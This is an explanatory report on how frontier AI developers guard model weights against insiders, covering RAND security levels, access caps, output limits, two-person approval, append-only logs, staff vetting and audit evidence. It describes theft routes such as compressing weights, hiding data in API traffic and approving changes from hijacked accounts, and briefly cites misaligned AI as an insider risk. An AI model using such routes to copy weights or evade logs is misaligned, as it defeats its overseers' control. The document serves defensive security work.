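# Evidence that insider-threat controls protect frontier model weights

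## Model weights, insiders and what a security claim must show

Insider-threat controls are the rules, technical limits and monitoring that an organisation uses to keep people with legitimate access from misusing it. At a company that develops frontier AI models (those at least as capable as the best of their time), the most valuable thing these people could take is the model's weights, which are stored as files. Developers say that their staff cannot easily steal these files. Two kinds of evidence can support this claim. One is a record of the controls in place, which an auditor usually checks. The other is a trial in which a tester with a working staff account attempts the theft and the developer checks whether anything stops or flags it.

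### What weights are and why nobody can recall a copy

Weights are the numbers that a model learns in training, arranged in very large matrices. They determine what the model does with any input, so whoever copies them can run the model. The research organisation RAND (2024), whose study of weight theft gave the field most of its vocabulary, singled them out because they are the product of everything costly about building a model: data, computing power and improvements in method. Estimates that RAND cited put the cost of training GPT-4 at $78 million and Google's Gemini Ultra at nearly $200 million. A thief avoids that cost and pays only to run the model, which RAND put at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (the word fragments that a language model processes), or about 750 words.

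A thief can also use the model without following the developer's rules. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 experts, explains that people who hold a model's weights can retrain it until its safeguards are gone, and that nobody can roll back every copy once the weights are available for download. That passage concerns models that developers released on purpose. A thief might keep a single copy that the police could seize, but the developer could never confirm that it was the only one. To help, an alarm must therefore come before the file leaves, or soon enough afterwards that someone can still get it back.

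The *International AI Safety Report 2026* reports no confirmed and publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. RAND had earlier counted at least one leading model, and arguably two, as irreversibly leaked, citing press coverage of Meta and Mistral. Meta had shared its weights with approved outside researchers before they appeared online, so the source was probably someone with permission to hold them. Whether that counts as theft depends on the definition. The lack of other documented cases is fairly weak evidence that weights are secure, because copying a file leaves the original in place and a company may never notice. RAND observes that most advanced intrusions run for years before anyone discovers them.

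Frontier weights run to terabytes, which helps defenders because moving that much data is easier to notice or block than moving a document. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a later RAND study, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) contrast weights, which a company can isolate as discrete files, with research insights, which sit in code, chat messages and people's heads. An engineer can't memorise a terabyte of numbers the way they could a training technique, so someone could at least test the claim that staff cannot take the weights.

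Developers cannot lock the weights away, because much of their work runs on them. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for the most sensitive models, lists training, fine-tuning (further training for a particular purpose), inference (running the model to produce answers) and interpretability research (examining what happens inside the model) as activities that need direct access. People have to build, run and repair the systems that do this work, but most of them do not need a copy of the weights. RAND points out that most uses of weights do not require unrestricted read access to the whole file, so a developer can route the work through software that lets people use a model without being able to download it. However, Thiergart (2025), in *Security*, a talk on protecting data centres and weights, noted that some weights were still on researchers'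 own machines and laptops, and expected companies to scale this back.

### Who counts as an insider

An insider is a person whose employment or contract gives them legitimate access to an organisation's systems or premises. Some recent work, such as *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (2026), extends the term to AI systems. According to the *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), insiders begin with valid credentials and familiarity with the systems, so they avoid the elaborate intrusion that an outsider needs. DiMolfetta and Croxton (2026), in *OpenAI bugging case highlights AI’s insider threat problem*, reported that researchers considered an alleged attempt to make recordings at OpenAI a reason for tighter controls on employee access.

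Insiders have different motives, and these affect which controls work. Careless insiders intend no harm, but RAND attributes a large portion of insider risk to their mistakes and poor security habits. For example, a researcher who leaves a model on a badly protected machine makes theft easier. Disgruntled insiders act on a grievance, while others act on a conviction, such as that their employer should be more open or that AI is advancing too fast. Bribed insiders act for someone else in return for money or favours. Coerced insiders act under threats, which may be aimed at their families.

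These types overlap. RAND notes that an adversary who recruits an employee can pose as anybody and fit the story to the employee's own beliefs, so some of the people who help do not know whom they are helping or that they are doing anything wrong. The adversary can later use a small improper favour to blackmail the employee. A background check that looks for debts and criminal records will miss a sincere person who has been deceived.

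Planted insiders differ from other insiders because they take the job intending to betray their employer. Intelligence services have long trained candidates for sensitive posts. A cheaper method has appeared with remote work. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) describes hiring schemes in which applicants use stolen identities and AI-generated images to get IT jobs.

An outsider who logs in with a staff member's stolen password appears in the logs under that person's account, with the same permissions. The outsider usually knows less about the systems than an insider and cannot ask a colleague for help, which may make the behaviour easier to spot. RAND treats the two problems as overlapping, reasoning that measures against insiders also reduce the risk from attackers who impersonate them.

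### RAND's attackers and security levels

When a developer says that its security is at "SL3", it is using a term from a RAND study. The study sorts attackers into five categories of "operational capacity" (OC1 to OC5) by the people, time and money behind a single operation. It then defines five security levels (SL1 to SL5) by which category of attacker a system can withstand.

| Attackers | Resources behind one operation | Level that should withstand them |
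|---|---|---|
| OC1: amateurs | One person with limited expertise, several days, up to $1,000 | SL1 |
| OC2: professional opportunists | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | SL2 |
| OC3: cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an insider with far fewer resources but significant access | SL3 |
| OC4: standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million, access to state resources | SL4 |
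| OC5: top-priority operations by the most capable institutions | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion, state infrastructure built over decades | SL5 |

RAND's scheme first requires protection against insiders at SL3, which it defines as a system that can likely thwart "cybercrime syndicates or insider threats". The threat model for SL2 leaves insiders out, although RAND calls them "one of the biggest risks for a system at this level". A developer can therefore meet SL2 without claiming any protection against its own staff. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one provider's commitment to security "at a level generally aligned with RAND SL 2". In May 2025 Thiergart, who co-leads an industry group working towards SL5, guessed that most frontier developers were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3. She stressed that companies do not publish this information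 and that the estimate was her own.

Even an SL3 claim needs careful reading. RAND put criminal syndicates and insiders in the same category because defending against them costs about the same, but it acknowledges that the measures only partly overlap. Evidence that a company has kept out skilled hackers is therefore weak evidence that it is protected against its own employees.

SL3 does not cover every insider either. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* gives expert estimates of the chance that a single operation in each category would succeed against an average technology company with basic security. For bribery and for extortion, the chance was no more than 20 per cent for OC1 and OC2, 60 to 80 per cent for OC3 and OC4, and above 80 per cent for OC5. For planting a candidate, it was no more than 20 per cent up to OC3, 40 to 60 per cent for OC4, and above 80 per cent for OC5. RAND generally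 assigned a defence to the lowest level whose attackers had more than a 20 per cent chance, which places defences against planted staff in SL4. An engineer paid by a foreign intelligence service is also harder to defend against than the lone insider of OC3, because the service brings its own resources. Tricking staff into giving up access had a 40 to 60 per cent chance even for amateurs, so a company should expect stolen accounts to be the most common form of the problem.

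These figures are rough. RAND describes them as a "center of mass" of opinion rather than a true average, and the experts disagreed widely about threats that work through people. "Success" meant any step that directly helped towards obtaining the weights, even though such a step falls far short of obtaining them.

For each level, RAND also lists a benchmark, a set of measures that it estimates to be the minimum for a system at that level. RAND says the benchmarks are "neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime" and should inform a security team's decisions without replacing them. Some of the experts it interviewed wanted the SL3 list to be a little stricter, and others a little looser. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* points out that the definitions also don't quantify the word "likely", so two companies could both claim SL3 and mean quite different odds. In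 a separate study of sectors such as nuclear power and health care, RAND found that a working compliance regime needs capable institutions, security requirements, a way to verify compliance, and enforcement. The benchmarks are at best a draft of the security requirements, and somebody still has to decide what would count as verifying them.

### Four questions inside one claim

One way to organise that verification is to write a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated setting. Operators of nuclear plants, railways and offshore oil platforms write them for regulators. The writer starts with one main claim, breaks it into smaller claims that would together make it true, and gives evidence for each. A reviewer can then see which claims lack evidence.

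The top claim here is that insiders cannot take the weights, but nobody could prove it in that form. The developer has to specify which models and staff the claim covers, over what period, what outside backing an insider might have, and how much remaining risk is acceptable. The claim then depends on the answers to four questions. Suppose the control under review is a software-enforced rule that two people must approve any export of weights.

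1. Does the control exist? The rule has to be in the running system. A policy document that nobody turned into software does not count.
2. Did it operate all year? Engineers may have switched it off for a week during an outage, and a thief needs only that week.
3. Does it cover every copy and route? The rule may guard the main store and leave out a backup or a copy on a research cluster. RAND gives this very warning: where less secure copies exist, a thief can still take the weights however good the rest of the security is.
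4. Does it stop or catch someone who is trying? If colleagues approve each other's requests without reading them, the rule is in force everywhere and a determined insider still gets through.

The claim fails if the answer to any of these questions is no. The fourth is the hardest to answer through a desk review because it depends on what happens when a person works against the system, while the first three concern only the system's state.

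A control attestation is a documented statement, usually checked by an auditor, that named controls existed and operated over a stated period. It directly answers the first two questions. Its answer to the third is only as good as the inventory behind it, since an auditor examines the systems listed there and would miss a forgotten copy. For the fourth, it supports at most an inference that sensible controls operating throughout the period should stop people.

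An insider-simulation exercise is an authorised test in which someone with valid staff credentials attempts a defined misuse while the defenders work as usual. It answers the fourth question directly, but only for the route the tester took and the defenders on duty. On the third question, finding an unguarded copy refutes the claim of full coverage, but failing to find one doesn't prove it. An exercise in March also provides almost no evidence about whether the control was on in June.

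RAND's benchmark for SL3, the lowest level that deals with insiders, includes both controls and tests of them. The controls include restricted access, approval by several people, monitoring and an insider threat programme, and the red-teaming (authorised attacks on one's own systems) must include "testing insider threats". A developer has therefore done only part of what RAND expects if it has a good audit but no exercise, or a successful exercise but no record of how its controls worked during the rest of the year.

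## How access limits, two-person approval and logging protect weights

Suppose a researcher needs to run code on a new model's weights to study its internals. If the developer follows RAND's SL3 benchmark, the researcher needs a permission that few colleagues hold and works through software that limits how much data can come out. Changing that software or copying the weights requires other people's approval, and every step leaves a record. These controls depend on one another. A limit on outgoing data gives little protection if one engineer can switch it off, and logging does little to stop a ten-minute theft if nobody reads the log until days later.

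RAND applies these controls to "sensitive interactions", which include direct access to the weights, any work on code that can reach the weights, and any change to code or settings that affect security. This breadth matters because an engineer who maintains the security systems is often better placed to steal the weights than a researcher who has authorized access to them.

### Least privilege

Least privilege means giving each person only the access their work needs, and only for as long as the work needs it. RAND lists the principle as early as SL1, but its SL2 benchmark still allows the whole relevant development team access to sensitive assets. At SL3, RAND sets numerical limits on access.

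| Kind of access | What the holder can do | Maximum number of people at SL3 |
|---|---|---|
| Output-limited | Run any code on the weights, with a cap on the data that comes out | 100 |
| Direct, on an isolated network | Work freely with the weights on machines that have no outside connection | 50 |
| Copying | Make a further full copy, with approval each time | 20 |

These caps are expert judgements, like the rest of the benchmark. If nobody held two kinds of access, the caps would allow 170 people to work with the weights in some form.

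A staff member requests one of these permissions for a particular task. Someone responsible for the system approves or refuses the request, and the software records and enforces any permission granted. Under RAND's SL3 benchmark, no one has persistent access, so permissions expire unless someone renews them. An engineer who moves to another team therefore loses access even if no one remembers to remove it, and a stolen account's permission may already have expired.

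Everyone else uses the weights through narrower software. RAND suggests functions that the security team has certified as hard to abuse, such as one that accepts text and returns only the model's answer. Certification is difficult because even a function that never copies the file can reveal a tiny piece of information about the weights, and someone who can call it often enough can recover all of them.

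Google describes a more ambitious version in a book chapter on least privilege. The engineers who keep its services running are working towards "Zero Touch", in which nobody has direct access to live systems and people make changes only through automated tools that behave predictably. This requires extensive automation and a dependable system for approval by several people, and the risk then comes from whoever can change the tools.

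In practice, the most serious weakness of least privilege is probably the people who grant permissions. Limiting copy access to 20 people gives little protection if 200 administrators can add themselves to the list. Managers can also fall into renewing every permission each month without asking whether the work is still going on.

RAND notes that many existing workflows, including popular software for debugging and interpretability research, need full access to the weights and so satisfy none of its permitted arrangements. The developer can rebuild the software, move the work to the isolated network, or grant an exemption, but an exemption restores the access that the rule was meant to remove. The isolated network has no output cap, so its protection depends on keeping phones and storage devices out of the room and on how little a person can memorize or carry out on paper. RAND expects it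 to become harder to be sure that nobody is carrying a digital device.

The draft SL5 standard is stricter about what people can run. Thiergart and colleagues place the weights in "Weight Enclaves", isolated parts of a network that already has no outside connection, and prohibit interactive coding there. Every program must pass testing and be cryptographically signed before it can run. These rules remove the SL3 option of letting 100 people run whatever they like on the weights, along with much of the flexibility that researchers value.

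### Limits on outgoing data

Even someone with permission to access the weights can't steal them if too little data can leave the data centre. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026), a paper on compressing the text that models produce, states that if only 10 GB leaves a data centre, an adversary cannot have stolen more than 10 GB of data. This limit holds whatever method the thief uses, so it comes closer to a guarantee than any of the other controls.

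RAND describes one way to build the limit at SL3. A server holding the weights has two connections. Researchers upload code and data through one, and results come back through the other at a restricted rate. The system compares the size of the output with the account's remaining quota and holds back the excess, so no person has to judge each request. It also records how much each account took and when.

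In RAND's example, each approved researcher can take out 1 GB a month, there are at most 50 such accounts, and the model's weights occupy 1 TB, or 1,000 GB. The time a theft would take is the amount of data the thief needs, divided by the number of accounts times the monthly quota:

months = data needed ÷ (accounts × quota per month)

| Accounts working together | Thief needs all 1,000 GB | Thief needs a tenth (100 GB) |
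|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 months (83 years) | 100 months (just over 8 years) |
| 50 | 20 months | 2 months |

In the first column, a lone insider has no realistic chance of copying the model, and even 50 colluding accounts need 20 months, by which time the developer will probably have replaced it. The second column is a better basis for planning because a thief may not need the whole file. Models still perform decently when each weight takes up only 4 bits, so RAND advises developers to assume that a thief would copy just those 4 bits, which is a quarter of the file if the original uses 16 bits per weight. Many models also have a mixture-of-experts design, in which only some parts of the model work on any given input, and RAND thinks that a portion such as 25 per cent of the weights might be enough to provide dangerous capabilities. Together, these reductions would leave a sixteenth of the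 file, about 63 GB, which 50 accounts could take in five or six weeks. RAND recommends assuming that the effective size is at most a tenth of the real one, and preferably less.

As compression improves, a transfer quota that was safe when the developer set it may be too generous two years later, even if the model is the same size. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) estimates how feasible theft becomes when the thief compresses the weights first, and recommends capping transfers between a developer's internal systems as well as external transfers.

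The total across all accounts matters more than the quota for each one, and RAND's illustrations lead to very different totals. RAND suggests holding total output to, for example, less than 1 per cent of the size of the weights per year. For a 1 TB model, a server that releases 400 KB an hour stays well within that limit, at about 3.5 GB a year, or 0.35 per cent. But 50 researchers who each use a full quota of 1 GB a month take out 600 GB a year, or 60 per cent. To keep 50 accounts within 1 per cent, the developer would have to limit each to about 17 MB a month. Two companies could both say that they follow RAND's advice on output limits while one releases more than a hundred times as much as the other.

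At SL3 the cap also covers only some of the ways to reach the weights. A company that sells access to its model constantly sends out text, and an insider might try to hide stolen data in that traffic. At SL4, RAND recommends using hardware to limit all continuous connections out of the protected area to a combined total of perhaps 5 per cent of the size of the weights per year. Hardware helps against insiders because nobody can raise the limit through software.

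A tight cap on all output disrupts service to paying customers. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* offers a partial solution. Text compresses far better than weights do, so a developer that compresses its model's answers can set a lower cap without cutting customers off. The paper also suggests a layered design in which the most capable model only answers short questions from a weaker model, which writes the full text. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025), which reports that Anthropic uses output limits, adds a rule that every message leaving the server must match an incoming request. It combines these measures with strong identity checks on privileged users and a quick way to revoke their access.

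Thiergart and colleagues make a hardware cap central to the SL5 design because it should prevent weight theft even if nobody notices the attempt. They leave the threshold open and explicitly assume that the weights are much larger than the outputs that need to cross the boundary. RAND similarly warns that the approach may become untenable if much smaller models gain dangerous capabilities.

The SL5 draft requires any transfer too large for the cap to travel on encrypted physical media. The cap doesn't stop an insider from carrying a drive out of the building, so protection for these transfers depends on who can authorise the copy, who holds the key and who accompanies the drive.

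### Approval by more than one person

Under multi-party authorization, the system blocks a sensitive action until at least two people approve it. For example, when an engineer proposes a change to the software that protects the weights, the system holds the change until enough people have approved it from their own accounts. It then applies the change and records who proposed it, who approved it and what changed. RAND requires this at SL3 for updates to sensitive code. It also calls for several people, including a key executive such as the chief information security officer, to approve each full copy of the weights. They agree on the number of copies beforehand, and each copy must stay within the same access controls as the original.

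A simple calculation shows why this helps. Suppose that 20 people can approve an action and that each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being disloyal, independently of the others. If any one of them can act alone, the developer is exposed whenever at least one is disloyal:

1 − 0.999²⁰ ≈ 2%

If the action takes two people, the developer is exposed only when at least two are disloyal. That means also subtracting the chance that exactly one is:

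1 − 0.999²⁰ − (20 × 0.001 × 0.999¹⁹) ≈ 0.02%

Requiring a second person to approve requests cuts the risk by about 99 per cent. That figure understates the benefit, because two disloyal colleagues still have to find each other, and approaching the wrong person would end the plot. A disloyal requester needs one accomplice if the requester counts as one of the two people, but needs two if two others have to approve. The chance that at least three of the 20 are disloyal is about 0.0001 per cent.

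Developers can also restrict who makes up the pair. Thiergart and colleagues require at least one "custodian", a person in the most heavily vetted group, to join any authorisation involving the weights. With 20 equal approvers, there are 190 possible pairs. If only three of the 20 are custodians, 54 pairs can act, and the chance of a disloyal pair falls to about 0.005 per cent. But an outside recruiter then knows which three people to target.

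The weakest part of the argument is the assumption, behind all of these figures, that team members become disloyal independently of each other. Suppose instead that a foreign intelligence service has a 1 per cent chance of targeting the team, and that each member then has a 1 in 10 chance of giving in. Each person's overall chance of being disloyal is still 1 in 1,000. The chance that at least one is disloyal drops to about 0.9 per cent, but the chance that at least two are rises to about 0.6 per cent, some thirty times the earlier figure. A second approver then removes less than a third of the risk. The conspirators' hardest problem is finding each other, and the service can solve it by introducing them or by directing both without either knowing about the other.

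It is hard to say how likely such a campaign is, but experts consulted by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues about the theft of research insights rated threats that work through people as highly feasible for attackers at every level, from amateurs upwards. Ordinary work also creates links between colleagues. People on the same team may share a grievance, a manager who can pressure them, or a conviction about what the company should do with its models.

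A loyal colleague who doesn't read the request gives no protection either. If approvers accept one request in ten without reading it, the developer's exposure in the original example rises from 0.02 per cent to about 0.2 per cent, because a single disloyal person can sometimes act alone. The real figure could be higher, since an insider who can choose the approver will choose one known for quick replies, and one who can resubmit will eventually find an approver in a hurry. Approvers are more likely to skip the reading when requests are long and frequent, so a developer that demands two approvals for everything may end up with less scrutiny of the few actions that matter.

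Emergencies also make the two-person rule harder to keep. When a service fails at night, waiting for a second person can prolong the outage, so many organisations keep an override that lets one person act at once. Thiergart and colleagues adopt guidance from NIST, the US standards agency, to consider the risk of dual authorisation where public safety needs an immediate response. For code that protects the weights, RAND calls it critical that nobody can bypass the approval, whether through a feature that forces a change, another route to the same files, or a software flaw. The two positions are compatible if the override can restore a service but cannot export weights or weaken their protection. If it can do either, everyone allowed to use it can again act alone, and the exposure in the example returns to 2 per cent.

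A thief may not need disloyal staff. After a person logs in, the system accepts commands from that device for a while, so an attacker who controls two employees' devices can propose a change as one employee and approve it as the other. At SL2, RAND asks for a hardware security key at every sensitive action, or at least whenever a short period, such as 60 seconds, has passed since the last check. At SL4, it adds a wait of at least 24 hours between proposing a change to the software around the weights and putting it into effect. The delay is meant to stop an attacker with several hijacked devices from finishing overnight, before the account owners have seen the change. It also helps against hasty approvals by colleagues, provided someone checks the queue of pending changes.

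Thiergart and colleagues list two further measures. Organisations can rotate approvers so that two conspirators cannot count on being on duty together. They can also enforce two-person approval cryptographically, by splitting a secret key between two people so that neither part works alone. An administrator who turned off the approval setting would then still need the missing part of the key.

Still, no design can make up for approvers who are easy to corrupt. IANA, which manages the master keys for the internet's naming system, has relied on multi-person control for years, and its *Root Zone KSK Operator Personnel Security Policy* (2025) states that neglecting personnel security "will jeopardize multi-person control". The 1 in 1,000 in the calculation therefore depends on the organisation vetting and looking after its staff.

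### Logs that an insider cannot rewrite

Each of these controls produces records that can reveal a slow theft while it is under way and let investigators work out afterwards who did what. The records may also deter people, which is why RAND wants employees to know that the company monitors what they do with the weights.

A useful log entry shows which account acted, what it did, when, under whose approval and how much data moved. RAND requires developers at SL2 to record all sensitive interactions in a "write-but-no-edit" system, usually called append-only storage, where ordinary users cannot change or delete old entries. Some systems also give each entry a short code calculated from its contents and the previous entry's code, so a later change to one entry invalidates every code that follows.

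Neither method helps if the event never reached the log. Software that records every request through the approved tool will miss someone who opens the underlying file by another route, and a forgotten copy on a research server may have no logging at all. RAND's SL2 benchmark requires the developer either to prevent researchers from making untracked copies inside the company network or to search for such copies regularly. An append-only log is evidence that nobody altered its entries, but showing that it is complete requires separate evidence about where the copies are and which routes lead to them.

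Administrators are the hardest case because they run the machines on which the log sits. One of them might stop the recording for an hour, delete the storage or, with control over the whole chain of codes, recalculate it from the altered entry onwards. Several measures make this harder:

- The developer can send entries at once to a separate system that other people run, so that no administrator controls both the weights and the evidence.
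- Changes to the logging software count as sensitive interactions under RAND's definition and so need two approvals at SL3.
- RAND also wants frequent comparisons at SL3 between the software in use and a protected reference copy, which should reveal that someone has modified the recorder.
- At SL4, it wants hardware to make the logs uneditable, for example by sending them to an isolated network through a device that passes data in one direction only.

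The last of these comes closest to removing the need to trust administrators, but it protects only the entries that arrive. If an administrator stops the source from sending entries, someone has to notice the gap.

At SL3, RAND combines automated searches of the logs for unusual activity with human review of a sample chosen at random or by risk. Sampling works much better against slow thefts than against quick ones. If reviewers check a random 2 per cent of sensitive actions, they have a 2 per cent chance of seeing a theft that takes one action and a 64 per cent chance of seeing at least one step of a theft that takes 50. An output limit therefore makes the log far more useful, because it forces a thief to act many times. Reviewers may still see a step without recognising it as part of a theft, and tests are needed to measure how well reviewers and automated alerts recognise such steps.

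At SL4, RAND instead wants every communication to match one of a small set of well-understood behaviours, with anything else raising an alert until someone has explained it. This is realistic for a server that does only a few things, but RAND concedes that it may not be feasible across a whole organisation. Researchers regularly do new things, so their normal work would constantly trigger alerts.

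### What the SL5 draft asks of people

The draft SL5 standard focuses mainly on personnel because it assumes an adversary in the strongest category, OC5. Thiergart and colleagues assign every position in the organisation one of five sensitivity levels, from ordinary corporate access to custody of the weights. The level determines how thoroughly the employer vets a person, how it monitors them and what conditions they agree to.

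Everyone fills in a background disclosure form modelled on the US government's security clearance form, though the employer can check it only against sources that a private company may lawfully use. At the top two levels, the organisation also interviews the person and their references. People at the third level report foreign contacts and accept restrictions on second jobs, those at the fourth also give notice of travel, and custodians also accept restrictions that continue after they leave. Monitoring ranges from periodic criminal-record checks and account audits at the lowest levels to intensive tracking of what custodians do on the most restricted systems. If warning signs appear, the insider threat programme, which brings together security, legal and personnel staff, can suspend the person's access.

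Physical access is restricted in a similar way. Only custodians may go unescorted into the areas that house the protected network, and two authorised people must be present at all times. Everyone else, including people at the fourth level and suppliers' technicians, must have a custodian with them throughout, and the organisation logs what they do. These rules address the risk of someone being alone in a room with the machines, which on-screen approval does not. Like paired approval, they depend on the second person being loyal and paying attention.

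Although SL5 is the higher security level, the SL5 draft calls for less frequent rescreening than RAND's SL3 benchmark. Under the draft, the organisation screens people again every 18 months at the lowest level and every 13 months at the highest, with extra checks after a change of role or a warning sign. The SL3 benchmark calls for extensive screening every six months for employees with access to the weights or other sensitive systems. The draft's closer monitoring between screenings may make up for the longer interval.

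Thiergart and colleagues describe the scheme as the strongest feasible private approximation of government clearances. They leave open whether private vetting can be enough against such an adversary or whether companies will need government help. They also give that weakness as a reason for dual authorisation, which is sensible but somewhat circular, since two-person control depends on how well the organisation has vetted both people. The hardware cap on outgoing data is the only part of the design that would still work if the vetting failed, as long as the thieves could not get at the physical media.

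## Showing by documents and audits that the controls are in place

A developer that has built these controls still has to convince outsiders that they are in place. It usually does this through a control attestation, in which management states which controls it has and an outside auditor compares that statement with the records the controls produce. Accountants developed the method mainly for companies that provide services to other companies. It applies fairly well to model weights, but it lets the developer largely choose what to promise and which systems to include.

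### From a control statement to an auditor's opinion

An attestation starts from control statements, which describe what a company does in terms that somebody else could check. METR's *System and Organization Controls Report* (2025) contains dozens of them. METR is a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, and it handles confidential information about unreleased models. It states that it reviews access rights every quarter and tracks any changes to completion, which an auditor can check by asking for the last four reviews. It also states that access depends on job role and function, a standard that almost any company would meet. A good control statement for weights makes clear to an auditor what would count as a violation. It might read: "The export tool refuses to make a full copy of the weights until two people other than the requester have approved it."

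Management also describes the system that the auditor will examine, so much depends on what it includes. METR included its evaluation platform but left out its developers' sandboxes (separate environments for trying things out) and all accounts outside production. Amazon hosts most of the platform. The auditor did not examine Amazon's controls, and its opinion holds only if they work. Exclusions like these are normal, but they could matter a great deal for model weights, because someone could easily leave a spare copy in a researcher's test environment.

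To check the export rule over a year, an auditor would want at least four sets of records:

- the list of accounts that can copy the weights, approve a copy or change the export tool, to compare with the list of people who should have those powers;
- an export of the tool's settings, with the history of every change, to see whether anyone switched off the second approval;
- the approval records for every copy that staff requested;
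- log entries from the storage system that holds the weights, showing which copies it actually made.

To find unapproved copies of model weights, an auditor has to start from the storage log and look for an approval for each copy, because starting from the approval records leads only to approved copies. The *SOC 2 Report for Certification Automation* (2026) for OneTrust, a company that sells compliance software, lists both directions among the methods used by the auditor, Schellman. Schellman also inspected the query that produced OneTrust's list of new employees, because anyone missing from the list could not be sampled. In an example from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, the auditor samples former employees and confirms through the ticketing system that the company revoked their access.

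An exception is a record that does not match the control statement, such as a copy of the weights that one person approved alone during an outage. The auditor notes the exception and judges whether the controls as a whole still worked. A company can receive a favourable opinion even when the detailed results list exceptions, so a reader concerned about weights has to check the test results for the relevant control.

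"No exceptions noted" does not always mean that the auditor saw a control working. One of OneTrust's controls is a background check on every new employee. Schellman asked a member of the compliance staff about it and noted no exceptions. But OneTrust had hired nobody during the year, so Schellman could not test whether the checks happened. Schellman disclosed this in the next line, but someone skimming the results column would count the control as passed.

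The finished report contains management's description of the system, its written assertion that the controls are suitable, and the auditor's opinion. Reports that cover a period also describe each test and its result, according to the US Department of Labor's *Comparison of SOC 1, SOC 2, and SOC for Cybersecurity Examinations* (2022). Schellman offered "reasonable, but not absolute, assurance" and warned that people can circumvent controls, as did METR's auditor. This caveat is standard, but it excludes insider theft from the assurance.

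### Design, operation and the main standards

Auditors distinguish between a control's design (whether it would work if staff followed it) and its operating effectiveness (whether it did work over a period). For example, a rule that a second person must approve each export of weights has a design flaw if the requester can approve the request from a second account. If the design is sound but an engineer disabled the rule for a week, the rule has an operating failure.

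SOC 2 is an examination under the standards of the AICPA, the American accountants' professional body. A Type 1 report covers only the design of the controls on a single date, which was 1 August 2025 for METR. A Type 2 report covers their design and operation over a period, which was the year to 30 April 2026 for OneTrust. Only a Type 2 report can show whether the export rule was on all year, and even that evidence stops when the period ends. METR's auditor signed its opinion four and a half months after the date it covered, and neither auditor vouched for the controls after the time its report covered.

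The AICPA's *2017 Trust Services Criteria* (2023) sets the criteria for SOC 2, but each company writes its own controls to meet them. One criterion is that the company manages access with least privilege and segregation of duties (splitting a sensitive task between people) in mind. METR lists four controls under it: quarterly access reviews, a written access policy, checklists for leavers and access based on job role. A frontier developer could probably meet the criterion with the same four, none of which caps the number of people who can copy the weights or requires a second approval. EY's *AICPA revises guidance on applying its Trust Services Criteria* (2022) explains that the AICPA's 2022 revision does encourage companies to consider contractors, vendors and the accounts that software uses, as well as employees.

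ISO/IEC 27001 is the main international standard for how an organisation manages security. A certification body checks that the organisation assesses its risks, chooses controls to deal with them, audits itself and corrects what it finds. The organisation must also state which of the standard's 93 reference controls it applies and explain why it leaves out the rest. A certificate normally lasts three years, with a shorter audit each year in between. The certificate is decent evidence that somebody is in charge of security but weak evidence about any single control, because outsiders usually see the certificate and its scope, not the tests.

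OpenAI's *Product compliance status* (2026) gives an idea of what audits at a frontier developer typically cover. It lists products such as ChatGPT Enterprise, the API platform and the coding assistant Codex for both SOC 2 Type 2 and ISO 27001, but does not list research systems or stored weights. The machines that serve these products must hold weights, so the audits may well cover some of the controls around those weights, but only the full report could show which. OpenAI makes its latest SOC 2 report, for July 2025 to June 2026, available to authenticated users of its trust portal.

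SOC for Cybersecurity, a less common AICPA examination than SOC 2, might suit model weights better. In the US Department of Labor's comparison, SOC 2 generally covers a system that provides a service, and only people who already know that system may rely on the report. SOC for Cybersecurity normally covers the whole organisation, holds management responsible for every control even when a supplier operates it, and produces a report for general readers. That report is less detailed, because it gives the auditor's opinion without the list of tests and results.

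NIST SP 800-53A, *Assessing Security and Privacy Controls in Information Systems*, is a guide for verifying that controls exist, meet their objectives and achieve the intended security. It defines three methods by which assessors can examine documents, settings or activities, interview the people involved about the control, and test a mechanism by running it under specified conditions and comparing the actual results with the expected ones. Assessors also decide how deep to go and how much to cover.

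For the export rule, an assessor would examine the tool's settings and interview the engineers on night duty about how they get an urgent copy approved. The assessor would also request a copy of a harmless file standing in for the weights, obtain only one approval and see whether the tool refuses. This test would go further than Schellman did, since Schellman asked staff, watched them work and inspected records. It is the closest an audit comes to simulating an insider, but it tests only the software, not the people who approve requests.

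### What a clean sample proves

Staff at a large developer may carry out thousands of sensitive actions a year, and auditors often check only a sample. Suppose that a share *p* of all the records are exceptions and that the auditor picks *n* records at random. Each record has a chance of 1 − *p* of being clean, so the chance that all *n* are clean is

(1 − *p*)ⁿ

If *p* is high, a clean sample would be a remarkable piece of luck. The usual convention is to rule out any *p* that would produce a clean sample less than 5 per cent of the time. Setting the expression equal to 0.05 and solving for *p* gives the upper limit on the true exception rate at 95 per cent confidence:

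*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

A similar calculation gives the limit when the auditor finds one exception.

| Records sampled | Upper limit with no exceptions | Upper limit with one exception |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 11.3% | 17.6% |
| 60 | 4.9% | 7.7% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1.6% |

These limits are loose. If staff carried out 10,000 sensitive actions in the year, a clean sample of 60 is compatible with nearly 490 actions that lacked proper approval. The true number may be zero, but the sample cannot show that. For a clean sample, the limit is roughly 3 divided by the sample size, so halving the limit means checking about twice as many actions.

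A single theft is much harder to find. If one of the 10,000 records belongs to a thief, a random sample of 60 has a 0.6 per cent chance of including it, and the auditor would need to check 9,500 records to have a 95 per cent chance. Sampling is a reasonable way to measure how reliably staff follow a rule, but a small sample is very unlikely to find one person who broke it once.

The formula also assumes that the auditor picks records at random from a complete list. Schellman reported that it used professional judgement to set its sample sizes and sometimes to choose the items too. An auditor who picks copies made at night, or by people about to leave, may well find more problems than a random sample would. But the limits in the table do not apply to such a sample, so a developer should not quote them for it. If an action is rare, such as 20 full copies in a year, the auditor can check every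 record instead of sampling.

### Checking every entry by machine

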